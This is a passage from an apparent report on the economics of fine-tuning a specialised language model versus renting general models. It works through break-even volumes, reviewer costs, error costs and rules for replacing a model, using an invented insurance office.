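A model that the organisation abandons after six months also costs 38.3 cents a page, four times as much as one that lasts 24 months. If analysts check every page and RegGenome's time estimates are right, the specialised model saves 53 cents a page compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, enough to cover its cost in every row of the table. If better prompts narrowed Gemini's gap as they did for Jev, the saving would be about 16 cents. The model would then pay for itself comfortably if it lasted two years and barely if it needed retraining every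 six months, but rebuilding it repeatedly would lose money.

### Retesting and replacing the model

The organisation should keep its labelled test cases in its own files, because a provider may close the platform that stores them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026. Each quarter the organisation can add recent documents so that the test still resembles the work.

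When a new model appears, the organisation runs it on the same cases as the current one, reusing the labels at no extra cost. Running 780 letters, the number given earlier for telling a 5% error rate from a 7% one, costs about $66 in fees on GPT-6.2 Astra and less than a dollar on GPT-6 Luna. If the new model does better, the organisation should test it again on fresh cases, because if ten models appear in a year and none is really better, there is up to a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly better by luck.

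A test can also become too easy to show which model is better. When Harvey (2026) added Claude Sonnet 5 to its software in June, the model scored 91.3% on the original benchmark but completed only 5.8% of the tasks on a stricter one. If all the candidates score above 90%, an organisation learns more by testing them on its hardest documents.

It helps to write the replacement rule before seeing any results, because a team that has spent months on a model will be reluctant to drop it. The money already spent on building it should not count. If A is the continuing cost per task, including fees, reading, errors and upkeep, K is the cost of switching, and N is now the number of tasks until the next review, the organisation should switch when:

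**A_current − A_new > K/N**

In the letter-sorting example, the specialised model costs 46.2 cents a letter before fixed cost. Ten hours of an engineer's time a month adds 3.3 cents at 30,000 letters, bringing the total to 49.5 cents. Suppose a new general model costs 3 cents a letter to run and makes mistakes on 4% of letters, the same as the specialised one, for a total of 49 cents. Switching would save half a cent a letter, but a $4,000 switching cost spread over six months would add 2.2 cents, so the organisation should keep the specialised model.

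The answer changes if the specialised model is due for retraining. Retraining costs $4,392, which adds 2.4 cents a letter over the same six months. Staying then costs 51.9 cents a letter, compared with 51.2 cents for switching, so the organisation should switch unless retraining would also reduce errors.

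## The whole bill worked out at three volumes

Suppose an insurance office uses a language model to extract the facts from claim forms, and a person reads every output. The office rents a large general model and is considering a small specialised one. The office and its figures are invented, but most of the figures are close to real ones from earlier sections.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
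| Fixed cost, F | $60,000 a year | Labels, engineering and upkeep that only the specialised model needs |
| Run cost, c, general model | 5 cents | A little above the 4.2-cent fee for Claude Opus 5.5 on the example job |
| Run cost, c, specialised model | 0.5 cents | An H100 that is busy about 4% of the time |
| Reading one output, R | $2 | Two minutes at $60 an hour |
| Correcting an error, W | $10 | Ten minutes at the same rate |
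| Escaped error, L | $100 | A refund, or the staff time a complaint takes up |
| Review share, s | 100% | The office's current practice |
| Catch rate, k | 0.9 | Close to the 0.88 that doctors reached on speech-recognition notes |

The price of error, P, is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $100, or $19.

The $60 hourly rate is a reasonable middle figure for American office work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers spent an average of $36.42 per hour worked on office and administrative support staff in March 2026, and $72.99 on professional and related staff. Both figures include benefits but leave out office space, software and supervision.

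An organisation that knows only its reviewers' wages has to add the cost of benefits. The median compliance officer earned $38.81 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) puts wages at 70% of what private employers spend on an hour of work, so a compliance officer costs about $55 an hour. Using the wage alone would put R at $1.29 instead of $1.85.

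### The bill for three models

The large general model gets 5% of forms wrong, and the specialised model initially does too. The third option, a small general model rented by the token, has an assumed error rate of 7%, as in the letter-sorting example.

The small general model's run cost is 0.2 cents, based on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic charges 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At those rates the example job would cost about 0.1 cents. But Willison found that the same text takes about 25% more tokens in Haiku 5.5 than in its predecessor, and that customers cannot turn off its reasoning. Adding 25% to the token counts and then 1,000 reasoning tokens raises the cost to 0.18 cents, which rounds to 0.2.

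| Cost per task | Large general (5% wrong) | Small specialised (5% wrong) | Small general (7% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cost | $0.050 | $0.005 | $0.002 |
| Reading | $2.000 | $2.000 | $2.000 |
| Errors | $0.950 | $0.950 | $1.330 |
| Total before fixed cost | $3.000 | $2.955 | $3.332 |
| **Total at 10,000 tasks a year** | $3.000 | $8.955 | $3.332 |
| **Total at 120,000 tasks a year** | $3.000 | $3.455 | $3.332 |
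| **Total at 12 million tasks a year** | $3.000 | $2.960 | $3.332 |

Only the specialised model's total changes with volume, because F/N falls from $6.00 at the lowest volume to 50 cents at the middle one and half a cent at the highest.

At 10,000 tasks a year, the specialised model cannot be the less expensive choice. The office's entire bill with the large general model is $30,000, so even a perfect specialised model that nobody had to check could not save enough to cover its $60,000 cost. Model fees are only $500 of the $30,000.

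At 120,000 tasks, the specialised model has to be about 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the general one to cost less, which means cutting the error rate from 5% to 2.6%. A specialised model that is wrong on 3% of forms still costs slightly more than the general one, at $3.075 a task.

At 12 million tasks, the specialised model costs less overall even if it is up to 0.21 percentage points less accurate. With equal error rates it saves $480,000 a year, which is small next to the $24 million the office spends on reading. That reading takes 400,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time staff. If the specialised model were 2 points more accurate, the saving would rise to about $5 million, so it would make sense to spend far more than $60,000 on accuracy. A training project as expensive as the one behind Harvey's Tenet, estimated earlier at $1.2 million, would add 10 cents a task at this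 volume if the office repeated it every year. If the resulting model cost as much to run as the rented one, it would pay for itself by lowering the error rate by a little over half a point.

### Changing one figure at a time

The break-even volume is F divided by the specialised model's saving per task before fixed cost. The first row of the table uses the office's original figures, and each other row applies the change described.

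| Change | Saving per task | Break-even volume (tasks a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal error rates) | 4.5 cents | 1.33 million |
| Specialised model 2 points more accurate | 42.5 cents | 141,000 |
| Specialised model 2 points less accurate | −33.5 cents | None |
| People read 70% of the specialised model's outputs, with the same catch rate | 64.5 cents | 93,000 |
| As above, but they read 80% of the general model's outputs | 24.5 cents | 245,000 |
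| Nobody reads anything, an error costs $1, and the specialised model is 2 points less accurate | 2.5 cents | 2.4 million |

#### Accuracy and the catch rate

Each percentage point of error rate costs 19 cents a task, so a specialised model that is 0.24 points less accurate than the general one loses its whole saving in run cost. The 19 cents is based on reviewers catching nine errors in ten. If they caught only half, P would rise to $55, and a specialised model that is 2 points more accurate would break even at about 52,000 tasks a year. Accuracy matters more to an office with weak review because more of the model's mistakes reach customers.

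The catch rate can also differ between the two models, for instance if reviewers trust the new one more. At a 5% error rate, each percentage point by which the specialised model's catch rate is lower adds 4.5 cents a task, as much as the model saves in run cost.

#### Selective reading

Reading 30% fewer outputs saves 60 cents a task, which sharply lowers the break-even volume. The saving depends on the reviewers' pay. If office support staff do the reviewing at $36.42 an hour, the saving falls to 36 cents and the break-even volume rises from 93,000 to about 147,000.

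If reviewers notice 90% of the errors in whatever they read, leaving 30% of the outputs unread keeps the overall catch rate the same only if those outputs contain no errors. In practice they will contain some. Selective reading still saves money as long as the unread outputs contain fewer than about 15% of all the errors, because the office then loses less from the extra missed errors than it saves on reading. If the scores were no better than chance, 30% of the errors would go unread, and the office would lose more than twice what it saved.

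People can review only some of a general model's outputs too, so selective review changes the comparison only when the share reviewed differs between the two models. If people could safely read only 70% of either model's outputs, both bills would fall by 60 cents and the break-even volume would return to 1.33 million.

#### Cheap errors

When an error costs $1 and nobody reviews the outputs, the large general model costs 10 cents a task, half of it run cost. A specialised model that is wrong on 7% of forms costs 7.5 cents a task before fixed cost, so it is cheaper above 2.4 million tasks a year despite making more mistakes. At 12 million tasks a year, it would still be cheaper if an error cost up to $2.

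But the small general model makes the same number of mistakes as this specialised model and costs only 7.2 cents per task, with no fixed cost to recover. It is therefore cheaper than both the specialised model and the large model at every volume. If the specialised model were wrong on only 5% of forms, it would become cheaper than the small general model at about 3.5 million tasks. When errors cost little, an office should start with a small general model and consider fine-tuning only if its volume reaches millions of tasks.

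When an error costs $19, the small general model can be about a quarter of a percentage point less accurate than the large one before its extra errors cost more than its lower fee saves. If it were as accurate as the large model, it would be the better rented option at all three volumes, and a specialised model with a 2-point lead would break even against it at 159,000 tasks instead of 141,000.

#### Fixed cost and run cost

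Every break-even volume changes in proportion to the fixed cost, F. The earlier estimate for building the anti-money-laundering model was about $23,000, and an engineer who spends ten hours a month on upkeep costs $12,000 a year. If those were the office's only extra costs, F would be about $35,000. A specialised model with a 2-point lead would then break even at 82,000 tasks a year, and would cost less than the large one at the office's middle volume.

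The run cost matters most when the two models are equally accurate, because it is then the only saving. The general model's run cost depends on how the office buys it. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for text read from the cache. If 6,000 of the 8,000 input tokens come from the cache and the work can wait for a half-price batch, the example job costs 0.96 cents instead of 4.2 cents. The specialised model's saving then falls to less than half a cent a task, and the break-even volume rises from 1.33 million tasks to 13 million, above the office's highest volume. If the specialised model ran on an H100 at full use, for 0.02 cents a task, it would break even at about 6.4 million.

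At low volumes, the assumed 0.5 cents for the specialised model holds only if the office rents a processor for just the hours it needs. A consumer RTX 4090 card that runs all year costs about $4,200. Over 120,000 tasks, that is 3.5 cents each, which leaves a saving of 1.5 cents per task.

### A worksheet

The table below lists the quantities in order of their effect on this office's result at 120,000 tasks a year. The last column shows how much the change in the third column would shift the cost difference between the two models.

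| Quantity | How to measure it | Example of a change | Effect per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year, N | Count last year's documents | 12,000 instead of 120,000 | $4.50 |
| Review share, s, for each model | Count the outputs people have to open | 30 points lower for one model | 60 cents |
| Reading cost, R, for each model | Log reading times and multiply by hourly cost with benefits | Half a minute less for one model | 50 cents |
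| Catch rate, k, for each model | Recheck a random sample of released outputs | 10 points lower for one model | 45 cents |
| Error rate, e, for each model | Run both on the same labelled cases | 2 points lower for one model | 38 cents |
| Fixed cost, F | Add up the labels, staff hours and upkeep that only the specialised model needs | $25,000 more | 21 cents |
| Cost of an escaped error, L | Average the refunds, complaints and claims over all escaped errors | $200 instead of $100, with a 2-point accuracy gap | 20 cents |
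| Run cost, c, for each model | Run a sample of real documents and read the token counts, or measure the use rate | The whole gap between the two models | 4.5 cents |

The half-minute in the third row is about the difference RegGenome's analysts estimated between the time it takes to correct a page labelled by their own model and a page labelled by Gemini.

The ranking depends on the job. If nobody reviews the outputs and an error costs $1, the review rows no longer apply and a 2-point accuracy gap costs only 2 cents per output. The run cost then ranks third, after volume and fixed cost.

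An organisation can often stop after the first few measurements. If N multiplied by the general model's cost per finished task is less than F, no specialised model can save money, however good it is. That rules out specialisation for this office below 20,000 tasks a year. If it is more than F, an office can try the small general model next, before paying for training examples.

### Mistakes that reverse the answer

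The most obvious mistake is to compare only the running costs. The specialised model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, yet at 10,000 tasks a year its total bill is three times as high. At 12 million tasks a year, a specialised model that is 2 percentage points less accurate than the large one saves $540,000 in running costs but adds more than $4.5 million in error costs.

Another mistake is to charge the specialised model for work that both models need. Suppose $25,000 of the $60,000 pays for labelled test cases and for connecting the model to the claims software. The general model needs those too, so the true F is $35,000. At 120,000 tasks a year and with a 2-point lead, the specialised model then costs $2.87 a task instead of $3.075, which makes it cheaper than the general model rather than more expensive.

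An office may also stop checking outputs because the new model is more accurate. Every error then escapes, and P rises from $19 to $100. A specialised model that is wrong on 3% of forms would then cost $3.005 a task before fixed cost, half a cent more than the general model with every output read. In this office, reading an output costs $2 and saves an average of $81 when the output is wrong, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of an error is above about 2.5%.

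Some comparisons improve only one of the models, but the office could also use its labelled examples to improve the general model's prompt. In the median case with Jev, Šuppa and Kopčan's search closed 72% of the gap. The same result here would cut the specialised model's lead from 2 points to about 0.6 and raise its break-even volume from 141,000 to nearly 400,000.

A measured lead is also uncertain. Detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 5% takes about 1,500 cases per model. Even then, a measured lead of 2 points is compatible with a true lead of anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points, which puts the break-even volume between about 87,000 and 377,000 tasks a year. The office's 120,000 tasks a year fall within that range, so the test could not settle the choice, and the office would do better to keep renting while it labels more cases.

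Finally, the specialised model may not last as long as the office expects. Suppose the yearly fixed cost of $60,000 includes $40,000 for half of an $80,000 build that should last two years. If a better general model replaces the specialised one after a year, the fixed cost for that year is $100,000, and a specialised model with a 2-point lead needs 235,000 tasks to break even.
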